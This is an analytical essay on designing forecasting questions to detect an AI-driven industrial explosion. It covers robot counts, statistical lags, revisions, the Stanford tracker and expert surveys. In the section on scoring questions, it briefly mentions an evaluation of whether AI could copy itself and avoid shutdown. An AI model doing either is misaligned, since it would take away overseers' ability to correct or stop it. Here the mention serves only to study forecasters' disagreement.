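Suppose that factories make 55,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, and that each robot lasts five years and can replace one physical worker. Suppose also that 2 billion people do physical work (Denain and Rivière say only "billions").

| Year | Humanoids made | Humanoids in service at year end | Share of manual workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55,000 | about 75,000 | 0.004% |
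| 2030 | 880,000 | 1.7 million | 0.09% |
| 2034 | 14 million | 27 million | 1.4% |
| 2037 | 113 million | 218 million | 11% |
| 2040 | 900 million | 1.7 billion | 87% |

Humanoids would not reach 1% of the manual workforce until 2034, but by 2040 there would be nearly as many of them as human workers. By 2037, factories would be making more humanoids than they now make cars.

The dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting number or how much work each robot does. Humanoids would pass 1% around the start of 2031 if output doubled every six months, but only around 2040 if it doubled every two years. Doubling the starting number, roughly what the Committee of 100's figure would imply, makes every date one year earlier. The dates would be two years later if each robot did a quarter of a person's work, and two years earlier if it worked around the clock and did as much as four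 people.

This also affects how to read Denain and Rivière's range. Counterpoint's third-quarter figure equals 64,000 humanoids a year. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 3.6 million by the end of 2030 without a sudden jump in demand. Production of 1.5 million a year would therefore be poor evidence that robots could do most manual work. A threshold above 5 million would be more informative.

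### Measuring the work robots do

A better unit would be autonomous working hours, meaning hours of paid work that robots do without a person controlling them. If one company ships 10,000 humanoids, but customers use only half of them, for two hours a day, and operators control them for 80% of that time, the robots work 2,000 autonomous hours a day. If another company has only 1,000 robots, but they work 20 hours a day and need an operator for 5% of that time, they work 19,000.

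No public source reports how much work robots in general do. Manufacturers could often collect this data from their robots' software, and companies that rent robots out have a commercial reason to track use. The IFR has started a dedicated survey of humanoid makers and could ask them for hours as well as units. The closest existing data are for driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission has required robotaxi companies to report trips and miles, and a mile without a driver is a reasonable unit of work. This measure still needs a rule for the time when remote staff help a stuck car.

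Robots per worker in a named industry is more practical, because the IFR already publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (IFR, 2026) puts the 2024 density at 267 in Western Europe, 204 in North America and 131 in Asia. The IFR also has figures for the car industry in more than 20 countries. A single industry could show a change years before the world total does. If all 1.7 million humanoids in the 2030 row above worked in an industry with 10 million employees, there would be about one for every six employees.

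Robot density rises when firms dismiss workers, even if they buy no robots. It also depends on employment data that can change drastically. The Robot Report gives China's density as 166 in 2024, but in November 2024 the IFR had put it at 470 for 2023. Dividing China's stock of robots by these densities implies about 37 million manufacturing workers in the older figure and 120 million in the newer one, so the IFR has almost certainly switched to a broader measure of employment. A question about a small industry could resolve "no" because of a confidentiality rule. Müller explains that if fewer than four companies contribute to a figure in the detailed tables, the IFR moves the robots to an "unspecified" category and shows a zero in the original one.

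The most relevant measure for an industrial explosion is the share of robot-making labour that robots do themselves. If robots do a share s of the work, each hour of human labour produces 1/(1 − s) times as much output as it would without robots. Raising the share from zero to 50% doubles output per human hour, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases output per human hour the most, and a forecasting question with a 50% threshold would miss that increase.

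No source reports this share either. A robot maker could exaggerate it by automating final assembly while its suppliers still made the reducers by hand, so a usable figure would have to cover the main suppliers too. Until someone collects that figure, the closest substitute is the IFR's count of robots in the machinery industry, which includes makers of machine tools and other industrial equipment.

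## Delays, revisions and ordinary fluctuation

A data series can measure the right thing but show a change too late to be useful. A revision or a recovery from a slump can also make it misleading. Before setting a threshold, a question writer should work out how long a real change would take to appear in the published figures and how large a change could occur by chance.

### Three delays

The time between a new AI ability and the first statistic that reflects it has three parts:

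total delay = (ability to investment) + (investment to working capacity) + (activity to published figure)

The first part is the hardest to estimate, and it can even be negative. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the steep rise in data-centre investment to expected as well as current demand. Most American firms were still using AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on productivity looked small. Investors in computing were paying for capacity before most of the benefits had arrived. Investors in other industries may want more proof; a steelmaker, for instance, would probably want to see robots running another company's mill before investing in them.

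The second part is mostly construction time, which ranges from about a year for a large solar farm to four years for a large gas plant. The third part includes the wait for the month or year to end and the publication lag, which is the time between the end of that period and the release of its first figure.

Suppose AI that can run a factory without people arrives on 1 January 2030. Investors take six months to react, and the solar farms they pay for take another 18 months to build. The farms start work in January 2032, and the first full-year figure for world electricity that includes them comes out around April 2033, 39 months after the AI arrived. Orders for machine tools would move much sooner. If investors placed them in July 2030, the industry's total for that month would come out in August.

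The same calculation also works backwards from a deadline. If a question about annual electricity generation has to resolve by the end of 2030, the last figure available covers 2029. On these assumptions, AI that arrives after the end of 2027 can't affect the answer unless investors anticipated it, so a "no" would not be evidence about whether AI arrived in 2029.

### Growth during the publication lag

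If a quantity has a doubling time D and the publication lag is L, the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

between the end of the period and the day the figure comes out.

| Doubling time | 1-month lag | 4-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 4 years | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2.83 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2.52 | 64 |

If output doubles every 12 months and a statistic is published with an 18-month lag, output on release day is already 2.8 times the reported figure. To keep this growth below 25%, the lag has to be shorter than about a third of the doubling time. Most annual statistics easily meet that condition in a slow takeoff, but few would if output doubled every few months.

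### Annual averages

Annual totals delay the signal further, especially when growth starts partway through a year. Suppose output is flat until 1 July and then grows steadily, doubling every year. With the old level set at 1, average output in the first calendar year is

0.5 × 1 + (2^0.5 − 1)/ln 2 = 1.10

Growth statistics based on annual averages lag behind a sudden acceleration. Suppose output is flat at 1 until the middle of a year, then starts doubling every year. Output ends that year 41% above its old level, but the year's average is only about 1.10, so measured growth is about 10%. The average for the next year is 2.04, a rise of 86%. Measured growth reaches the true rate of 100% only in the third year.

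Part of that 86% had also happened before the second year began. If growth had stopped on 31 December, the second year's average would still have been 29% above the first's (1.41/1.10). Economists call this the carry-over effect or statistical overhang, and forecasters use it routinely (Tödter, *The carry-over effect and its value in forecasting annual growth rates*, 2011). It can make the annual average move in the opposite direction from output during the year. In the US in 2009, for example, output averaged 2.5% less than in 2008 but rose by 0.2% between the last quarter of 2008 and the last quarter of 2009 (EconoFact, *How Fast Did the Economy Grow Last Year?*, 2019).

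Monthly data allow two quicker comparisons. One compares a single month with the old level or with the same month a year earlier. The other uses the total for the latest 12 months, updated monthly. The next table shows how long each takes to register a 50% rise over the old level, excluding any publication lag.

| Measure | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every four years |
|---|---|---|
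| Single month | 7 months | 28 months |
| Rolling 12-month sum | 13 months | 34 months |
| Calendar-year total | 13–25 months | 34–46 months |

The rolling 12-month sum lags the single-month figure by about six months, because the months in it are about six months old on average. Waiting for a calendar year to end can add up to 12 more months without improving accuracy, so a question should use the rolling sum wherever the source publishes monthly figures.

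Monthly figures give the earliest signal but are too erratic to settle most questions. If random monthly errors are independent and average 3%, the error in a 12-month total is about 0.9%. A leap day adds 3.6% to February's output at a plant that never stops. Annualised rates magnify such noise. The Federal Reserve reported in July 2026 that US industrial production had grown at an annual rate of 4.0% in the second quarter, but it was only 1.1% higher in June than a year earlier.

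### Which version of the figure

A data vintage is the version of a statistic as it stood on a given date. The choice of vintage can matter a lot. In 2015, after an economic census, China's statistics bureau raised its figures for coal use by 12–14% for every year since 2005, according to Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew, in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*. The revision added roughly 10 EJ to the 2013 figure, which is nearly 2% of the world's primary energy and more than its usual annual growth. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) reports that the revision also raised figures for China's total energy use by up to 11% in some years, and that the bureau's abstract gave no specific explanation.

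Anyone who divided the new figure for 2014 by the old figure for 2013 would have found growth of nearly 14%. In fact, coal use was flat. Growth rates within one vintage were much more stable than the levels. For 2001 to 2013, revisions changed annual growth by an average of 0.38 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.93 and a maximum of 4.9. (The unit mattered too. The preliminary figures showed a 2.9% fall in tonnes of coal in 2014, while coal use measured by energy content rose by 0.06%.)

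Taking both numbers from the same edition is normally enough protection, but it would have failed here. IEA's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China* applied the new data only to 2011–13 and left earlier years until the following summer, so until then the agency's series contained a false jump between 2010 and 2011. A question should therefore rule out comparisons across any break the publisher has flagged. China has usually held these censuses every five years, so the next should cover 2028, which falls within the period that many current questions cover.

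A change of base year can also alter the meaning of a threshold written as an index level, such as "above 125". The US industrial production index was 102.6 in July 2026, with 2017 as 100. In November, the Federal Reserve moved the base year to 2022, which changed the index number for the same output. A relative threshold, such as "20% above the highest earlier 12-month average", would avoid this problem.

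A question writer has to choose between the first release of a statistic and a later one. The first release comes sooner, and later revisions don't change what it reported. But early estimates often fill gaps in the data by extending recent trends, so they would probably understate a sudden acceleration. Later releases are usually more accurate, but revisions to China's preliminary coal growth, for example, usually take about 18 months. An economy doubling every year would grow to 2.8 times its size in that time.

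Whether a question resolves on the first release or a later one should depend on how far the first figure is from the threshold. Suppose revisions follow a normal distribution and are similar in size to those for Chinese coal growth. If the first figure is one percentage point below the threshold, the chance that a revision carries it over is about one in four. If it is three points below, the chance is under 1%, though the true chance is probably higher given the 4.9-point revision. When the threshold is far above ordinary growth, the first release is good enough. When it is closer, the question could resolve on the first release if the figure is at least five points from the threshold, and otherwise on the edition published a year later. Revisions matter most when growth is near zero. The Deep Dive reports that the 2025 revision to US manufacturing figures changed 2022 from a year of expansion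 to one of contraction.

Identifying a release only by its usual name is also risky. BEA, the agency that compiles US GDP, normally publishes a first estimate 30 days after a quarter ends and a third after 90 days (BEA 2026). After the government shutdown of late 2025 delayed its source data, BEA issued an "initial" estimate that combined the methods of its usual first and second estimates, and scheduled an "updated" one for January. A question that depended on "the second estimate" would have had no clear answer. The question writer could have avoided this by asking about "the first official figure covering the whole quarter" instead.

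### Setting a threshold above the noise

Suppose a series normally grows by 3% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Over five years, normal growth is about 15%, ignoring compounding. How much higher the threshold should be depends on whether good years tend to follow good years. If the correlation between one year's deviation from normal and the next year's is ρ, and it fades geometrically after that, the standard deviation of total growth over n years is

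σ √(n + 2[(n − 1)ρ + (n − 2)ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1)])

where σ is the standard deviation for one year.

| | Years independent (ρ = 0) | Years correlated (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of five-year growth | 4.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Growth exceeded 5% of the time | 22% | 26% |
| Growth exceeded 1% of the time | 25% | 31% |

Someone who ignored the correlation might choose a threshold of 22% and expect a false alarm one time in 20, but the real rate would be about one in seven. Most economic series have this kind of persistence because booms and recessions last more than a year.

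The 1% figures are less reliable than they look because sixty years of data contain only 12 separate five-year periods, too few to show how often extreme growth occurs. A sensible threshold is the higher of the calculated figure and the fastest growth on record. It must also be low enough for a takeoff to reach it by the deadline. If no number meets both conditions, the deadline is too early or the series is too noisy.

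### From Nordhaus's tests to the Stanford tracker

The economist Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, made an early attempt to look for AI-driven growth in official statistics. Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year and proposed six signs that one was approaching:

- Firms can easily substitute machines for workers.
- Productivity growth is rising.
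- Capital's share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing faster than output, at an increasing rate.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- More and more productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

Only the two signs about rising shares were present, and both pointed to a distant date. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation.

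This estimate is weak because it assumes a linear trend, whereas both takeoff views expect the trend to curve. In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter still took the tests as some evidence against an early singularity, arguing that slow growth tends to persist and that the recent stagnation might delay an acceleration by 20–40 years. The commenter also thought that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data. The argument about persistence is reasonable for growth driven by the usual causes, but much weaker if AI removes the need for human labour within a few years.

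The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns this approach into a monthly Transformation Tracker with 12 US indicators. The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The researchers dropped two others because they are hard to measure, and dropped the ratio of capital to output because it might rise while firms build machines and fall once those machines become very productive. The additions include interest rates, energy use and electricity generation.

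The tracker classifies each indicator in six steps:

1. The researchers arrange the indicator so that a rise points towards transformation. They convert a share s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. They fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. The model lets each deviation from the trend depend on earlier ones, which allows for booms and slumps that last.
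3. They use the fitted model to simulate an artificial history, then fit the model again to that history. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the original fit is.
4. From each new fit, they simulate possible paths after 2019. These paths fluctuate around the trend's value in 2010, held flat, and do not continue the trend.
5. They compare a one-year moving average of the real data with the same average of the simulated paths.
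6. They label the evidence "contradictory" at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations, "neutral" between the 20th and 80th, "mild" from the 80th up to the 95th, and "strong" from the 95th upwards.

The readings of 1 July 2026 were as follows:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | 10-year real interest rate; computing and communications equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
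| Neutral | growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; primary energy use |
| Contradictory | none |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports no decisive evidence of transformation. Its tally for May was seven neutral indicators, three mild and two strong. The tally has since changed because the real interest rate moved from neutral to mild, although the tracker's description of it stayed the same. The rate had apparently just crossed the 80th percentile.

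Six indicators above the 80th percentile are weaker evidence of change than they may seem, because several of the indicators overlap. Software appears in two and capital's share of income in three, so one underlying change can move several at once. If nothing had changed since 2010, six or more would land above the 80th percentile only about 2% of the time, but that figure holds only if the indicators are independent.

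The 2010 baseline is a larger problem. Take an indicator that has risen by 0.2 points a year since 1997, with ordinary fluctuations of about 1.5 points. By 2026, it would be 3.2 points above its 2010 level, enough for "strong" evidence even if its growth had never changed (before allowing for uncertainty in the fit). Both of the tracker's strong readings continue long upward trends. The researchers chose this baseline deliberately, because they count the persistence of such trends as evidence. That makes sense for judging whether the economy is moving in the direction their theory predicts, but the strong readings don't show that AI has changed anything, because both trends began long before the current boom.

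The same choice sets a stricter test for an indicator with a falling trend. Growth in US electricity generation slowed between 1997 and 2019, so it has to rise back above its 2010 rate before it counts. Its "mild" reading is therefore a real reversal of the trend. But data centres explain much of that reversal, and they are weak evidence about takeoff speed.

The tracker relies on US data, so it could miss an industrial boom that began abroad. Interest rates and capital's share of income can also move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing or weak competition. The method would be more useful for takeoff questions if someone applied it to world electricity and machinery output and compared each with both the present baseline and an extrapolated trend. An indicator that passed the 95th percentile on both would have departed from its historical trend as well as from its 2010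 level.

### Rebounds

Recovery from a slump can exceed a cut-off based on normal growth. If output falls by a fraction f, a full recovery requires growth of f/(1 − f), which is 25% after a 20% fall and 100% after a 50% fall. A country that lost half its output in a war and restored it within a year would meet the growth rate for a fast takeoff without producing more than it had before the war.

The pandemic gave many series a milder version of this problem. The figures for output, electricity and robots below are approximate.

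| World series | Growth in 2021 | 2021 compared with the previous peak | Growth per year since that peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Total output | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Electricity generation | 6% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Industrial robot installations | 31% | 22% | 7% |

The previous-peak test removes nearly all the apparent acceleration in primary energy and half of it in total output. It removes much less of it in electricity, because generation barely fell in 2020. Much of the growth in generation in 2021 was ordinary growth that the pandemic had postponed, which only the last column shows. Robot installations had peaked in 2018, so the 22% rise covers three years. A question with a threshold close to ordinary growth should therefore also require a minimum annual growth rate since the peak.

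Quarterly and annual figures can differ for the same slump. KBC's *Pandemic also ‘infects’ Belgian economic growth rates* reports that Belgian output at the end of 2020 was 4.8% below its level a year before, while output for the whole year fell 6.2%. The previous peak and the new figure should cover periods of the same length, since the best single quarter is normally higher than the best full-year average.

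With this test, a slump can hide the start of a real takeoff. After a 30% fall, output has to grow by 43% to regain its old peak. That takes almost four years at 10% annual growth, but six months if output doubles every year. The delay is shortest when growth is fastest, so the test suits questions about very rapid growth.

### Ranking the series

The table ranks the main series by how soon their figures could reflect a decision to invest. Each total adds the time before activity rises, one full reporting period and the publication lag. These rough estimates assume that extra electricity needs new power plants. An annual series can take up to a year longer than its total if activity rises just after January.

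| Series | Before activity rises | Reporting period | Publication lag | Earliest figure | Ordinary fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese machine-tool orders | under 1 month | month | 10 days | 1–2 months | very high |
| TSMC revenue | 3–5 months | month | 10 days | 4–6 months | high |
| World crude steel | 3–6 months | month | 3–4 weeks | 5–8 months | moderate |
| US machinery output | 3–9 months | month | 15 days | 5–10 months | moderate |
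| World machinery output | 3–9 months | quarter | 11 weeks | 9–15 months | moderate |
| US electricity generation | 1–4 years | month | about 2 months | 1¼–4¼ years | low |
| World electricity generation | 1–4 years | year | 2–4 months | 2¼–5¼ years | low |
| Industrial robot installations | 6–9 months | year | 9 months | 2¼–2½ years | high |
| World output | 1–2 years | year | 3–4 months | 2¼–3¼ years | low |
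| Data-centre electricity use | 1–3.6 years | year | 4 months | 2¼–5 years | low |
| World primary energy | 1–4 years | year | 4–6 months | 2¼–5½ years | low |

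## What forecasters have answered, and which questions divide them

People with very different views about AI give similar forecasts for data centres in 2030, but their forecasts of how very capable AI would affect the world's energy use can differ more than thirtyfold. To separate views of takeoff, a question writer has to ask about such wider effects and choose a threshold that could plausibly be reached by the deadline under at least one of those views.

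### The METR pilot

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to forecast well, ran a pilot survey on what would follow if AI automated AI research. They surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding forecasting record. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

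METR measured AI progress by effective compute. The growth in effective compute from an old model to a new one is the factor by which developers would have to increase the old model's computing power to match the new model, using only algorithms from the old model's time. They would have about three months to adapt those algorithms. If the new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Forecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress would then be at least three times as fast as it was in those six years.

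This definition is hard to apply because no single benchmark fairly compares models with very different abilities. METR addressed this with an imaginary panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value. Some participants still seem to have understood the terms differently.

METR also asked about four extreme events, as signs that AI had transformed society. They included world energy consumption doubling in one year, which would indicate extremely fast growth, and halving in one year, which would indicate a collapse. The median answers were as follows:

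| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme events | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the figures on acceleration as evidence that experts disagree about automated research. But the two groups differed much more on what would happen outside the AI companies.

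METR then asked how likely the extreme events would be if AI progress sped up threefold or tenfold. Both groups gave much higher probabilities, but they raised them by similar proportions, so the gap remained. If the acceleration doubled everyone's estimate, for example, an expert would go from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster from 0.4% to 0.8%. The expert's estimate would still be 45 times as high, and the gap in percentage points would have doubled.

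The participants' written reasons explain why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use that much because there would be physical and technical barriers and people would intervene. Learning that AI research had sped up would therefore not settle the disagreement about power plants and factories.

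A doubling of energy use in one year is probably too high a threshold for a question that closes around 2030, because the answer could be "no" whichever view of takeoff is right. In Binder's model, electricity output first doubles four to five years after full automation, and annual totals are slow to show a sudden acceleration.

The pilot was also very small. METR warns that its eight experts do not represent AI experts in general, and that some of the medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

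### What Metaculus forecasters expect for energy

Metaculus has collected a few forecasts on energy use and economic growth. *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?* compares energy consumption with its previous peak. *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions, including *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) and *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual GDP growth?*. Most questions in the series assume that AGI does not cause human extinction, so their forecasts leave out the worst outcomes.

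| Forecast | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year in which energy use exceeds 130% of every earlier year | 2082 | 2040 and 2196 | 39 | December 2024 |
| Energy use five years after AGI | 422,000 TWh | not given | 28 | November 2025 |
| World growth five years after AGI | 9.3% a year | 3.4% and 20.4% | 25 | October 2024 |

The median forecast for the jump in energy use is 2082, 27 years later than Metaculus' median for a similar jump in world output. A later date for energy makes sense because energy use has historically grown more slowly than output. But the exact year means little, because the question had 39 forecasters and they put a quarter of the probability after 2200.

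The two forecasts for five years after AGI look inconsistent. The world used 178,899 TWh in 2022, according to the Our World in Data figure in the Manifold prediction market question *When will global energy consumption exceed 200 thousand TWh?* The Metaculus energy question closes at the start of 2036, so this calculation assumes AGI arrives at the end of 2030. If energy use grows until then at 2.1% a year, the average that Nachtrieb and Smith give for the past 60 years, it reaches about 212,000 TWh. It would then have to grow about 15% a year to double to 422,000 TWh in five years.

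If the growth forecast of 9.3% a year is an average over the same five years, output would grow by 56% in total. Each past doubling of output came with about 60% more energy use, so at that ratio energy use would rise by around 35%, to 287,000 TWh. For energy use to double at the same ratio, output would have to grow by about 22% a year, which is above the upper quartile of the growth forecast.

An industrial explosion might need more energy per unit of output than past growth did, which would explain part of the difference. A late AGI could explain it too. If AGI came around 2048, ordinary growth would already have raised energy use to about 312,000 TWh. Most likely, the growth forecast was out of date, since it is a year older than the energy forecast. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a year of 25% growth in world output about 3.4 years after AGI, which fits the energy forecast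 much better.

Under the Energy Institute's current accounting rule, the world used only about 164,500 TWh in 2024, so a forecast of 422,000 TWh implies even faster growth.

### A thousandfold rise in energy use

In a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo and Erdil each gave a median date for when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Kokotajlo gave 2031 and Erdil gave 2177. Erdil's date requires energy use to grow by an average of 4.6% a year, about twice the historical rate. At the historical rate, the increase would take until about 2346.

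Nobody wants to wait until 2177 to score a forecast, so a reader tried to work out what Kokotajlo's date implied for 2027. Constant growth from 2023 to 2031 would put energy use in 2027 at

1000^(4/8) = 31.6

times its 2023 level. The reader offered a €10,000 bet that it would be lower. Kokotajlo replied that he had never expected constant growth. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. His median for energy use in 2027 was therefore the same as the reader's.

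His timetable does imply a figure that someone could check before 2031. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. If they all come in the three years from 2029 to 2031, energy use doubles every 3.6 months, and the total for 2029 is already 3.9 times the total for 2028. If the growth starts a year later, 2029 looks normal and the jump appears in 2030. So a good question for both people is whether energy use in 2030 will exceed 130% of the highest earlier annual total. Question writers should ask each forecaster for a year-by-year path as well as a date, then find the first year in which the paths differ by more than ordinary growth and data revisions could explain.

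The 2031 date also depends on AI finding much faster ways to build things. With present techniques, the fastest rate in Binder's model is one doubling every 0.8 years, so ten doublings, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase, would take eight years. 1,000 times today's energy use is about a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so much of that use would probably have to happen in space, where no statistical agency collects data.

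In their November 2026 discussion, Kokotajlo still expected events to move quickly, while Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. If energy use doubled every two years from 2040, the thousandfold rise would come around 2060, more than a century before 2177. Erdil either would now give a much earlier date or expects something other than a labour shortage to hold growth back.

Kokotajlo turned down the bet and a later one on superintelligence, partly because money would be worth much less to him after AGI. He would have preferred to receive $10,000 immediately and repay $20,000 in 2028 if AGI had not arrived, but he noted that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. So his refusal is only weak evidence that he doubted his forecast.

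### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1% at the time.

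A rise from 1% to 7% in five years is growth of nearly 50% a year, about the rate at which the IEA says electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew in 2025. The forecast for 2030 therefore mostly extends current growth, which is consistent with every view of takeoff. After 2030, the expected share grows by only 5–6% a year.

We can't tell from that slowdown whether the panel expects a takeoff, because AI's share of electricity also depends on how much everything else uses. If AI and everything else both used twice as much electricity, AI's share would stay at 7%. In an industrial explosion, factories would need so much power that AI's share might fall. It would be better to ask for terawatt-hours, with separate questions for AI and for the rest of the grid.

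Questions about AI's share of world electricity have a similar problem. The 94 forecasters on Metaculus' *In which year will AI infrastructure account for 10% or more* gave an 86% chance that AI will not use a tenth of the world's electricity before 2031. All data centres used only about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, so someone who expects a software-led takeoff in 2029 could easily give the same answer as someone who expects no takeoff.

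Data-centre capacity doesn't divide forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts from late 2025 of the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres (those with at least 100 MW). For the end of 2030, the median expert expected 92 GW and the median superforecaster 86 GW, compared with 36 GW in 2024. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant.

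LEAP's panel has underestimated AI progress in at least one case. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that took only five correct solutions out of 15. The panel's dates for AGI also look late compared with the forecasts of November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

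LEAP asked its expert panel how many of its members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best fitted AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after a reader complained, since someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

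*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. This survey is more useful for finding a question that divides people, because its questions were about the economy under a specified level of AI. Experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. The METR pilot found the same pattern with much smaller groups.

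In the survey's "rapid" scenario, which is close to full automation, by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that the 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for US growth in this scenario was 3.5% a year, with an 80% interval for 2050 of 1% to 7%. Even at 7%, the economy would take ten years to double. Binder's model, which assumes similar robots, gives growth of about 26% a year with ordinary saving.

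In mid-2026, LEAP's experts thought fast growth a little more likely when they considered rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 as 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

Some economists argued that power plants, data centres and automated factories take years to build. Others said that firms are slow to reorganise around new technology, or that no developed economy has kept up double-digit growth. Data on construction times could test the first argument well before GDP data could.

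### Scoring questions by how far they would move people

Two people can give very different answers to a question and still learn little from the result. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each side would learn from a question's answer. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change these estimates the most.

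The researchers used two measures. Value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a probability p and a "yes" answer a probability c, and would change p to p₁ after a "yes" and p₀ after a "no". A standard measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the expected fall in uncertainty is

H(p) − c H(p₁) − (1 − c) H(p₀)

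In one of the researchers' examples, a person gives the catastrophe a 25% chance (p) and the question a 20% chance of resolving yes (c). Their probability of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% after a yes (p₁) and rise to 29.7% after a no (p₀). Learning the answer would remove, on average, about 5% of this person's uncertainty about the catastrophe. For at least half of each group, the best questions were at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

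A question's value of discrimination is how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

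A question can narrow a gap in expectation only if the two people disagree about how likely a "yes" is. Suppose they agree that its probability is c. If a and b are their present estimates, with subscripts 1 and 0 for their estimates after a "yes" and a "no", the expected gap afterwards is

c|a₁ − b₁| + (1 − c)|a₀ − b₀|

This is never smaller than the present gap, |a − b|, because each person's present estimate is the average of their two possible later estimates.

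Under METR's condition that AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects, the gap between the two groups' estimates for a threefold acceleration shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. Suppose both groups give this condition a 30% chance. For their estimates to be consistent, the gap must grow to about 16 points if AI falls short, so the expected gap is still 12.

The same method can compare physical questions. Suppose a believer gives an industrial explosion before 2050 a 60% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%, a gap of 55 points. They agree on how likely each question is to resolve "yes" if an explosion happens and if it doesn't. The last column below weights the "yes" and "no" outcomes using the average of the two people's probabilities for "yes". All the probabilities are invented.

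| Question | Chance of "yes" with / without an explosion | Believer's / sceptic's chance of "yes" | Gap after "yes" | Gap after "no" | Expected narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale data centres exceed 90 GW at the end of 2030 | 60% / 50% | 56% / 51% | 58 points | 51 points | 0.3 points |
| World energy use doubles in one year before 2031 | 1% / 0.01% | 0.6% / 0.06% | 15 points | 55 points | 0.3 points |
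| World machinery output rises 50% above its earlier peak within three years, by 2035 | 50% / 2% | 31% / 4% | 41 points | 41 points | 14 points |

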